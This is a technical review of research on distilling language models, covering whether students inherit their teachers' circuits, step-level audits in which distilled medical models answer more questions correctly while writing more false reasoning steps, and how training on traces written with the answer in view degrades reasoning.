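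Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved this circuit into the student's shallower stack, but a simpler explanation is that the student started with it. DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, so its layer 4 may have started with the weights of GPT-2's layer 9. In the counting circuit, Haskins and Adams matched heads 4, 11 and 1 in the teacher with heads of the same number in the student. With 12 heads per layer, such matches would be unlikely if the student had learned these functions from scratch. They also fit the finding by Stanton and colleagues that a student copies its teacher much more closely when it starts near the teacher's final weights. Checking the student's heads before distillation would show which explanation is right.

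The researchers suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit within the student's layers, but they base this on two circuits in one pair of models. The models' outputs also differed overall, as the student's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, was about 50% higher than GPT-2's. That loss is visible, and any direct test of the name task would reveal the student's failure on it. But the average error did not indicate which ability the student had lost, since its performance was almost unchanged on one task and below chance on the other.

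### Training a student to match the teacher's circuit

If a student performs worse because it uses a different circuit, training it to use the teacher's circuit should help. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) tested this with a Llama 3 teacher of 8 billion parameters and students of 1 and 3 billion. The two tasks were tracking which object is in which box and inferring what a character believes after someone moves an object while the character is away.

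The researchers first disabled heads one at a time in both models, and paired each student head with the teacher head whose loss left a similar level of performance. They then compared paired heads using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measures how similar a head's outputs are for every two inputs in a batch, does the same for the other head, and checks whether the two sets of similarities agree. The result runs from 0 to 1. Training reduced

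loss = task loss + λ × Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over the paired heads, the task loss measures the student's error on the teacher's answers, and λ sets how much the internal match counts. The table gives the accuracy of the larger student after different kinds of training. "Circuit heads" means that training changed only the heads in the student's circuit.

| Training | Box task | Belief task |
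|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads | 77% | 62% |
| Answers and paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| Answers and whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| Paired heads without answers | 73% | 55% |
| (Teacher) | 85% | 76% |

Matching the paired heads produced the best student on both tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether the smaller student had acquired the teacher's method on the box task. The average CKA of paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but only to 0.41 after training on answers alone. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the text to the object in the relevant box. The student heads paired with them gave that object 37% of their attention before training and 56% afterwards. The rank correlation between the importance of student heads and that of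 their teacher counterparts also rose, from 0.18 to 0.55.

These tests are good evidence that part of the mechanism transferred. The accuracy gains are weaker evidence that the mechanism caused the improvement, because matching heads also gives the student more information from the teacher than the answers contain. The comparison with random pairing does not rule out this extra information as the cause, since random pairing trains heads towards the wrong targets, which can itself lower accuracy. Whole-layer matching is a fairer comparison, and paired heads beat it by three percentage points on the box task and two on the belief task. Matching heads without training on the answers barely helped on the box task and lowered accuracy on the belief task.

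The study also did not compare students with equal accuracy but different circuits, or test them on altered versions of the tasks. It therefore shows that circuit matching can make a student more accurate, but not that an equally accurate student with a different circuit would be less reliable.

### Larger distilled reasoning models

Researchers have studied features in large reasoning models, which are patterns of internal activity that accompany recognisable kinds of text, but have not mapped full circuits for tasks such as competition mathematics. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) compares DeepSeek's distilled Qwen students (1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights) with the Qwen models they were trained from. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network that represents the activity of two models with one shared list of features.

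The student and its base model shared most of the 32,768 features. A few were specific to the student, and the largest student appeared to have more of these. Some became active when the student questioned its own work, often with the word "wait", and others when it checked a calculation. Removing features that were stronger in the student made it less likely to produce words such as "wait" and "therefore", but had little effect on the base model.

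Strengthening a single feature could also change how the student reasoned. Asked for the next number after 1, 2, 3, it originally wrote 289 words and answered 6. With a self-questioning feature strengthened, it wrote 970 words and answered 4. Strengthening a feature linked to drawing conclusions shortened its solution to a set of equations from 842 words to 461, with the same answers. These individual examples do not show the effect on accuracy over many problems. The study also compared each student with its base model, not with its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so it shows what distillation added but not what the student failed to learn.

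In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that such students depend on most by estimating how much each block of weights contributed to behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. In the 8-billion-weight Llama student, the highest-scoring block was in the final layer's MLP and held 0.7% of the model's weights. Rounding only this block to 3 bits per weight, which leaves eight possible values for each stored number, lowered average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from 65.2% to 48.9%.

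The importance scores did not always predict which blocks would reduce accuracy most when rounded. The corresponding block in the first layer ranked last among the model's 32 layers, but rounding it cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42.2% to 6.7%, a larger drop than rounding the top-ranked block caused. The pattern of important weights differed considerably from the original Llama model's, which suggests that distillation produced it.

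The same study found that models with similar reasoning scores differed widely in how much knowledge they recalled. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 83.1% on the three benchmarks and its 32-billion-weight Qwen student 82.2%. The study also used MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, here from memory. DeepSeek-R1 answered 17.0% of them exactly right, the Qwen student 2.7%, and a Llama student with 70 billion weights 13.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with its weights stored at about 2.5 bits each, and none removed, still scored 17.0%, so Zhang and colleagues attributed the loss to having fewer weights. The Qwen base model may never have learned these facts, so the gap doesn't show that distillation erased them, and the study did not trace it to a changed circuit.

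### When a changed circuit makes a model less robust

A student with a different circuit is not necessarily worse at a task. GPT-2 has an MLP that pushes it towards repeating the last number in a count, and disabling this MLP slightly improves its score. DistilGPT-2 has no equivalent MLP. Haskins and Adams also checked which tokens each model's next-number head promoted most. The last number given, which is a wrong answer, was among the top five in 59% of examples for GPT-2's head and 4% for DistilGPT-2's.

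Students lose more performance than their teachers when researchers disable their components, and this is the clearest link between a changed circuit and lower robustness. But users do not disable a model's attention heads, so the result matters in practice only if something else disturbs the same components. Haskins and Adams expect unfamiliar inputs to do so, but they did not test their own models on such inputs. They cite earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues in which distilled models were less robust to altered inputs.

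Developers round models' weights to make them cheaper to run, so this disturbance occurs in practice. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the 8-billion-weight Llama student to 3 bits, its average accuracy was 46.0%. Keeping the final layer's MLP, about 2% of all the weights, at full precision raised this to 52.6%. This links part of the accuracy loss to a small part of the student. The researchers did not round the same part of DeepSeek-R1 separately, so the student may be no more fragile there than its teacher. At 4 bits, the two largest students lost little or no accuracy.

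For altered inputs, the most direct evidence comes from image models. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) compares distillation methods on training images in which an irrelevant feature goes together with the correct label. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, for example, a student can label cows correctly by detecting grass, and its error appears only when a cow stands on sand. The methods differed significantly in how well their students withstood such data. The paper concludes that limiting the harm appears to require a student that matches both the teacher's predictions and the strategy behind them. The experiments used artificially added misleading features, and the paper leaves naturally occurring ones and other kinds of data, such as text, to future work.

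## Better answers with less accurate written steps

Finding changes inside a network takes special tools, but anyone with the relevant knowledge can check a model's written steps. Evaluations of student models rarely include this check. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked the steps of one model before and after distillation on medical questions. The model's answers improved, but its steps became much less accurate.

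### How the audit worked

The student was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher wrote solutions to training questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam. The researchers fine-tuned the student on the solutions that reached the right answer. They then gave the original and distilled models 1,273 test questions and sampled 64 answers to each question.

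For the audit, they took the first of the 64 traces and split it into at most 12 steps, at its numbered points or paragraph breaks. A second language model, Kimi-K2.6, acted as judge. It saw the question, the right answer and a single step without the rest of the trace, so a plausible overall argument could not hide a false claim. Its instructions were to ignore tone and confidence and to label the medical content correct, wrong or uncertain. The measure was

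step error rate = wrong steps ÷ (wrong steps + correct steps)

which leaves out the uncertain steps.

Distillation improved the student on the usual measures, accuracy and calibration, but made its written steps less accurate. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, and the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right fell from 0.096 to 0.034. The step error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher's own traces on the test questions.

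### Questions that both versions answered correctly

The results come closest to showing a hidden loss on 784 questions where the audited trace ended with the right option both before and after distillation. The step error rate on these questions still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the change question by question, the increase was 12.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 14.1).

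The error rate rose partly because the distilled model wrote fewer correct steps. By the judge's counts, the average trace had about 6.2 correct and 1.8 wrong steps before distillation, and 3.8 correct and 2.3 wrong afterwards. Even with the same number of wrong steps, the loss of correct ones would have raised the rate to 32%. The number of wrong steps per trace rose by about 28%, which is less than the error rates suggest.

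### Where the extra correct answers came from

The model's pass@1 rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Majority-vote accuracy rose more, by almost ten points, because on many questions the correct answer had already been close to winning the vote.

Suppose the right option gets 26 of 64 votes and a wrong one gets 30. If three samples move from the wrong option to the right one, the vote becomes correct, although the model's pass@1 on that question rises by less than five points. To see how often distillation reversed a vote, the researchers ranked the right option among the answer options by how often the original model had chosen it.

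| Rank of the right option before distillation | Questions | Change in its share of votes | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 points | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 points | 123 | 0 |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 points | 21 | 0 |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 points | 8 | 0 |
| Never chosen | 48 | +18.5 points | 7 | 0 |

After distillation, the model correctly answered 159 questions it had previously got wrong, and got 40 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. In 123 of the 159, the right option was already the original model's second choice. The original model had produced the right answer at least once on all but 48 questions, a pass@64 of about 96%. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had so few options.

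The step error rate rose in every row of the table, so the difficult questions that the model had newly learned to answer do not explain the increase. The table covers 500 questions, and the average increase, weighted by the number of questions in each row, is about 8 points, half the main estimate. Jiang and colleagues do not name the judge they used for this table, and a more lenient judge could explain the difference.

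A multiple-choice answer can improve without better steps because it carries little information. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A trace of seven or eight steps contains many separate claims about symptoms, mechanisms and drugs. A model can rule out a wrong option for a false reason and still choose the right one, or make a mistake that a later step corrects. Developers often keep only the traces with correct answers when they prepare training data. The results on the 784 questions show that this filter would let many false steps through.

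### How far to trust the judge

The step labels are the weakest part of the evidence because a language model supplied most of them. Other judges and one human expert gave very different error rates but always found more errors after distillation.

| Judge | Original | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6, without the right answer | 28.8% | 46.2% | not reported |
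| GLM-4-32B | 9.7% | 17.3% | 6.9% |
| GLM-4-32B, not told to ignore style | 11.6% | 26.0% | 6.4% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Clinical expert, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The results from the two smaller judges are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because those judges labelled more than half of all steps uncertain. If every uncertain step were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for GLM-4-32B (when told to ignore style) and 0.25 points for Hunyuan-A13B. It would still be about 18 points for Kimi-K2.6, which labelled only 9% of steps uncertain.

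The clinical expert did not know which model had written each step. If each of the three models supplied about 50 of the 150 steps, the 13-point gap between the original and distilled models would have a standard error of roughly 9 points, so this check alone could not establish the increase. The gap between the teacher, at 2.4%, and the distilled model, at 40.7%, is clearer.

Mistakes by the judge matter most if they affect one model more than the other. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the wrong steps and, by mistake, a share f of the correct ones. Then

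measured error rate = f + (s − f) × true error rate

If s and f are the same for both models, the measured increase is too small, because it equals the true increase multiplied by s − f. The bigger concern is that f may rise after distillation. The original model often wrote numbered outlines, while the distilled one wrote smoother prose, which might cause more false alarms.

The researchers tested this by rewriting the original model's steps as prose and the distilled model's steps as outlines. The error rates were 26.1% for the original model and 47.7% for the distilled one. Cutting both models' traces into pieces with the same number of words gave rates of 59.1% and 77.3%, higher than before because each piece could contain several claims. Differences in style or step length are therefore unlikely to explain the increase. However, the rewriting test depends on Kimi-K2.6, which rewrote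 the steps, checked that their content had survived and judged the results.

Knowing the right answer may have biased the judge on one type of step. Steps that proposed or compared diagnoses showed the largest rise in errors, from 31.1% to 61.8%, but a judge who knows the diagnosis may mark any alternative as wrong. When the judge wasn't given the answer, the error rates for these steps were 33.2% and 43.3%, and the increase was no longer statistically significant.

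The absolute rates also call for caution because a judge can overcount errors behind correct answers. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the judge flagged 15 steps in correct answers, but a human expert confirmed only 7 of them as errors. The sample is small and comes from a different subject.

### Other students, teachers and subjects

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other models and tests. The table gives the accuracy of one answer per question and the step error rate according to Kimi-K2.6.

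| Student | Test | Accuracy | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA (medical) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedBullets5 (medical) | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
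| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

The larger Qwen students' step error rates also rose after distillation, but by less than Qwen3-8B's. The effect on Qwen3-8B was also smaller with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B with its long reasoning mode turned off. Majority-vote accuracy on MedQA rose to 78.8%, compared with 84.4% under the stronger teacher, and the step error rate rose to 41.1%, compared with 50.3%.

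On MedMCQA, overall accuracy was almost unchanged, but the distilled model's step error rate was 17 points higher. A developer who compared the two models by accuracy alone would see them as equivalent.

Mistral-7B improved on both measures. It started with the lowest accuracy and a high error rate, so it probably had the most to learn from the teacher. But the improvement in its steps is uncertain, because the judge gave no clear verdict on 14.9% of them after distillation and almost none before. If all of those steps were wrong, the error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

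The error rate on ARC-Challenge did not clearly change. It fell by 0.6 points across all steps but rose by 1.1 points when averaged by question. The original model already answered most of the questions correctly, and Jiang and colleagues note that the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer.

On GSM8K, the step error rate rose while accuracy barely moved, as on MedMCQA. The researchers do not count this as a replication because the teacher's steps, with an error rate of 8.8%, were already less accurate than the original model's. The distilled model may have learned some of its mistakes from the teacher, but its error rate ended up higher than the teacher's. The judge was unsure about 13.5% of the distilled model's steps and only 0.7% of the original's, so the increase in error rate could be anywhere from 3.1 to 15.9 points, depending on how many of those steps were wrong.

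Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest when a short answer reveals little about a long explanation and the student can imitate expert writing without knowing the facts behind it. The results fit this account, but no experiment varied one of these conditions alone.

### False steps and steps that did not cause the answer

The audit tested whether each step was true, not whether it influenced the answer. A trace is accurate if its claims are true and faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. A pupil who remembers an answer and then copies a valid proof from a textbook has written an accurate but unfaithful explanation. An explanation can also be faithful but inaccurate, as when a pupil reasons from a false belief and writes that belief down.

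In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how much reasoning traces influence answers to medical questions. They call a trace decorative if it does not cause the final answer. A decorative trace may still help a reader check the answer. It is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what caused the answer.

The researchers damaged the reasoning traces of 14 models by deleting, reordering or altering steps, or by cutting off the second half. They then had the models continue from the damaged text. The median change in accuracy was about zero. A distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% with or without the damage, and HuatuoGPT-o1, another distilled model of that size, scored 55% without it and 56% with it.

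The researchers also edited the questions, in one example changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute condition and chose the same drug. Across the models whose traces they could examine, the trace did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians found that nearly all such edits left the original answer defensible, so the unchanged answers were not necessarily wrong. But the traces often left out information that a careful doctor would have mentioned.

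If answers depend little on the trace, a student model can write more false steps without losing answer accuracy. The damage test does not fully show that answers depend so little on the trace, because the models could still see the question and might have solved it again. Xu and colleagues also did not test any model before and after distillation.

Jiang and colleagues did make that comparison for one form of decorative reasoning, in which a model chooses an answer first and then writes claims to support it. To test whether the distilled model had learned to do this, they stopped each trace after every step, added the words "The answer is (" and measured the probability of each option. If the model had chosen its answer in advance, that option should have had a high probability before the first step and kept it throughout.

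Distillation made the model less committed to an answer at the start. Before the first step, the probability of the model's eventual answer was 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. Its lowest value during the trace fell from 0.69 to 0.49, and the distilled model settled on its answer slightly later. Even so, 0.64 is well above the 0.25 expected from chance, so the distilled model still had a strong leaning before it wrote anything.

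Jiang and colleagues also checked whether distillation had damaged the model's ability to express caution. They found a single direction in the original model's internal activity that controlled words such as "might" and "possibly". Removing it cut the probability of these words from 0.504 to 0.0017 at points where the model was likely to use them. The distilled model still hedged about as often as the original, so its accuracy fell without a matching change in expressed doubt. In a separate, smaller set of training runs, they froze the layers around this direction during distillation. With Kimi-K2.6 as the grader, the step error rate was 43.8% with those layers frozen and 44.3% without, so changes to these layers are probably not the main cause of the errors.

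In a controlled study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) show that small models can produce a false step alongside a correct answer. They trained student models to answer questions about short passages. A fixed rule generated each training trace, which named the question type and the relevant fact, so a program could check both parts without a judge. Some students learned from correct traces and others from deliberately false ones, but every training example had the correct final answer.

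Bhambri and colleagues found that training student models on false traces did not consistently reduce accuracy. One test question gave a passage listing a man's employers and their dates, and asked where else he worked during his time at Haigazian University. A Llama student trained on false traces identified his 1959 job at an air force college as the relevant fact, which was several years too early, but still gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia. They also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems.

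A false reasoning step can do harm even if it had no effect on the answer, because a doctor may believe it or a developer may use it to train another model.

### Why a student might write more false claims

Neither explanation that Jiang and colleagues tested accounts for the extra errors. Another possibility is that the student learned to make detailed claims like the teacher's without having the teacher's knowledge.

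In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that such training causes factual errors. They fine-tuned models with 4 and 7 billion weights on ordinary responses and on versions limited to what the model already knew. The method that reduced factual errors most kept a claim in the training text only if the base model could recall it consistently.

Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a model that learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about a meaningless code name did not cause such mistakes. The errors therefore seem to come from overlap between similar facts, which medical training text would contain in large numbers.

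*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a student model with 4 billion weights that learned to look up numbers in memorised tables and pass each result to the next step. Trained with reverse KL, it followed the format perfectly but got most of the lookups wrong, for example writing 0135 instead of 8135. When trained with forward KL, a student of the same teacher gave the right numbers. The medical student models learned from the teacher's text, which is closer to forward KL, so this example shows only that a student can learn the form of a trace without its content.

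If missing knowledge explains the medical result, a student's written steps should lose less accuracy when its teacher's claims are closer to what the student already knows. The smaller increase under the weaker teacher fits this prediction. A direct test would be to strip the medical traces of every claim the student could not recall, retrain the student and repeat the audit.

### Audits with different results

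*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) partly contradicts the medical audit. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 medical questions with written reasoning. GPT-4o extracted the medical claim from each step and compared it with textbook passages. The paper's results show the share of correct claims rising from 49.7% to 63.4%, but its introduction gives a smaller average gain of 6.2%.

The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen2.5-7B model was a base model without instruction training, so it may still have had to learn basic medical question answering, as Mistral-7B probably did. Qwen3-8B already wrote competent medical explanations before distillation. The judging methods also differ, since a judge with a textbook can check each claim against an outside source, whereas Kimi-K2.6 relied on its own knowledge and the answer key.

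The same study reports that the steps became less informative. After each step, another model measured its perplexity on the right answer, which is lower when the answer seems more likely. The study's measure of information gain is the average fall in perplexity per step. Adding up the falls cancels all the intermediate values, leaving

information gain = (perplexity before the trace − perplexity after it) ÷ number of steps

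The average on medical questions fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Traces with nearly twice as many steps would lower the average this much even if they led to the answer just as surely, so the drop does not show that the reasoning was less sound.

Many models also write flawed steps without any new distillation. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) used three language-model judges to check traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Between 50% and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, had an average step score below 0.8, where 1 means every step is correct. In the paper's example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes the result as 12. Both the multiplier and the product are wrong, but the answer is right. An auditor who checks only the distilled model could therefore mistake errors that were already there for damage from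 distillation.

Another approach is to check whether a student writes the same kinds of step as its teacher. In *Cognitive Flow*, Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025) labelled steps in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and three of its students by type, such as calculation or conclusion, then compared how often one type followed another. The students could reproduce the teacher's pattern under some conditions but diverged from it on simpler mathematics problems. The method does not check whether a calculation is correct, so a student could match the pattern perfectly with false steps.

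Distillation can make steps more accurate when they are checked during training. *CausalOPD* (2026) describes a method that finds the first wrong step in a student's attempt and trains the student at that point. Across three domains, including medicine and law, the distilled student's average score for correct reasoning paths was 83.2%. With access to the knowledge base used for checking, the undistilled student scored 41.2% and the teacher 78.3%. Three human raters, who did not know which method had produced each solution, agreed with the automatic judgments in more than 90% of cases. By contrast, the medical training traces in Jiang and colleagues' study had passed a check of the final answer only.

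## Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

A model that can see the solution may write a correct trace without having to find the solution itself, and checking the final answer doesn't reveal this. Developers sometimes show the model the solution on purpose, either to get traces for problems it cannot solve alone or to use it as a teacher for a copy of itself. In several experiments, student models trained this way became much worse at hard problems, even when every training trace ended in the right answer.

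### How seeing the solution changes a trace

A solver without the solution has to try an approach, notice that it is failing and go back. A teacher that sees the solution has little reason to do this, so its traces are short and confident. A student trained on those traces learns to reason the same way, but it has no solution to follow when it is used, and it seldom reconsiders a wrong approach.

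Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed this explanation in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They first tested how seeing the solution affects a DeepSeek student with 7 billion weights. They used 100 mathematics problems that the student solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts, and counted ten words that often express doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column of the table gives the count divided by the length.

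| Help in the prompt | Share correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Trace written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including its working | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The model used an average of 8.8 doubt words per response when it could see the full solution, down from 182.5. Most of the drop came from shorter traces, but the count per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds. Showing the model the final write-up had little effect even though it contained the answer, so seeing the answer alone can't explain the drop, which occurred when the model had a whole line of reasoning to follow.

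Kim and colleagues describe the help by how much it reduces uncertainty about a correct response:

information = uncertainty without the help − uncertainty with it

They conclude that doubt falls steadily as this information increases. The definition makes the full solution at least as informative as the other kinds of help, but it does not determine the order of the two middle rows.

One problem is to count the ways to place eight non-attacking rooks on a 9 × 9 chessboard so that all are on the same colour. Without the solution, the model considered and dropped several counting methods before noticing that the white squares split into a 5 × 5 block and a 4 × 4 block. With the solution in view, it went almost directly to the split. Both traces correctly gave 40,320, but only the one written without the solution showed how a solver might find the idea.

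### Fine-tuning on correct traces

Kim and colleagues tested whether the difference matters for a student by fine-tuning the same model on two sets of 800 correct responses it had written itself. It wrote one set without help, in responses of about 12,000 tokens each, and the other with the full solution in view, in responses of about 2,000 tokens each.

| Test | Before | Trained on unaided traces | Trained on solution-guided traces |
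|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

The researchers held the correctness of the training data constant. The loss shows up in ordinary test scores, so only a developer who judges the training set by its answers would miss it. The experiment doesn't establish whether the loss came from the traces' lack of doubt or from their much shorter length.

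In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told models to proceed without expressing uncertainty, but did not show them the solutions. They collected 800 correct traces from each model and fine-tuned it on its own traces. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek student fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the 32-billion-weight one fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Three Qwen models also got worse, but they started at 13% to 17%, and their losses amount to only two to four of the test's 30 problems each.

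The companion paper compares each student only with the model before training, so fine-tuning itself might have caused some of the loss. But the first paper found that fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model on its unaided traces lowered its score on the same test by less than four points.

### Writing towards a known answer

Developers also use a weaker form of help. When a model fails to solve a problem, they show it the final answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Zelikman and colleagues introduced this practice in 2022. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Qwen3-8B on 935 mathematics problems. The model wrote two traces per problem without the answer and two with it. The researchers kept the first correct trace of each kind, used only problems that had both, and trained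 one student on each set. The programming row in the table comes from a separate pair of students trained on 379 programming problems.

| Test | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |
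| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so training on its own unaided traces did not harm it. On MATH-500, the students were equally accurate on the easiest problems but about 20 points apart on the two hardest levels. They did not differ reliably on the multiple-choice tests, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the fact that those tests need little derivation. A developer who used only multiple-choice benchmarks would miss the damage.

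Trace length was not the cause in this study. The researchers shortened each unaided trace to the length of the matching trace written with the answer shown, then trained another student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

The more informative difference was how early a trace first stated the answer. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the trace in 47.4% of the training traces written with the answer shown and 26.6% of the others. The students learned this pattern. On test questions, where neither student could see the answer, the rate was 48.7% for the one trained on answer-shown traces and 36.5% for the other.

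Lee and colleagues also compared the students on only the 387 problems that both students and the original model had solved. The student trained on answer-shown traces still gave its answer early more often, in 45.2% of cases compared with 35.8% for the other student. This is one of the few comparisons in which both students' individual answers are the same. An early answer isn't itself an error, though, and the size of the gap depends on how "early" is defined. These figures count answers given in the first fifth of the trace, which covers more text for the answer-shown student because it wrote longer traces. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

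Deleting the early answer gives better evidence that it matters. The researchers trained a student on only the 438 answer-shown traces that stated the answer early. It scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and repeat runs scored 66.0% and 71.8%. A student trained on unaided traces for the same problems scored 94.0%. Removing just the line that first stated the answer from the answer-shown traces, typically about 300 characters, raised the score to 88.8%.

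The instruction mattered more than seeing the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it before revealing it at the end, the student scored 90.7%. Under two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. The harm therefore came mostly from asking the model to justify a conclusion, which is consistent with the weak effect of the final write-up in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

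The penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models. It was larger for models whose rate of stating the answer early rose more when they could see the answer (correlation 0.96). A developer can measure that rise before training anything. The model with the smallest penalty, DeepSeek's Llama student with 8 billion weights, still fell from 77.8% to about 65% under both kinds of training.

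On MATH-500, the Qwen3-8B student trained on answer-shown traces wrote 29% more text than the other student and gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4%. These results do not fit the picture of a model that is too brief and too sure. The student had learned from traces written without any need to search for an answer, and when it had no answer to work toward, it often kept writing until it reached the length limit.

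### Self-distillation on the student's own attempts

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that is given the solution and scores the student's attempts. The student never trains on the teacher's traces, but it can still pick up the teacher's style, because training discourages every word that the teacher would be unlikely to write.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, give an example from a geometry problem. The student wrote "But wait" during an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. A larger teacher that could see answer information gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student had given it, so training would have discouraged the student from questioning an attempt that failed. Kim and colleagues measured the gap between student and informed teacher over many tokens and found that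 it was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average at words expressing doubt.

Kim and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a problem and rewards those with correct answers. For the DeepSeek student, GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%, while self-distillation with the full solution lowered accuracy by about 40%. The drop was larger when the teacher learned along with the student instead of staying fixed.

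Their most relevant case for hidden degradation is Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode turned on and a teacher that saw only the final write-up. Self-distillation and reinforcement learning reached comparable scores on the training problems. On AIME 2024, however, the self-distilled model got worse as training went on, while the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed roughly level. This decline did not show up in the training scores, but those are averages, so the models may already have differed on individual training problems.

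One AIME problem shows how such a model can fail. It asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. The self-distilled DeepSeek model correctly worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8. It then left out the second condition and counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids. It checked only that the example in the question fitted, which cannot reveal that a count is too high. The model trained by reinforcement learning used both conditions and got the right answer, 45.

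Kaur and colleagues tested self-distillation independently on five reasoning models. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

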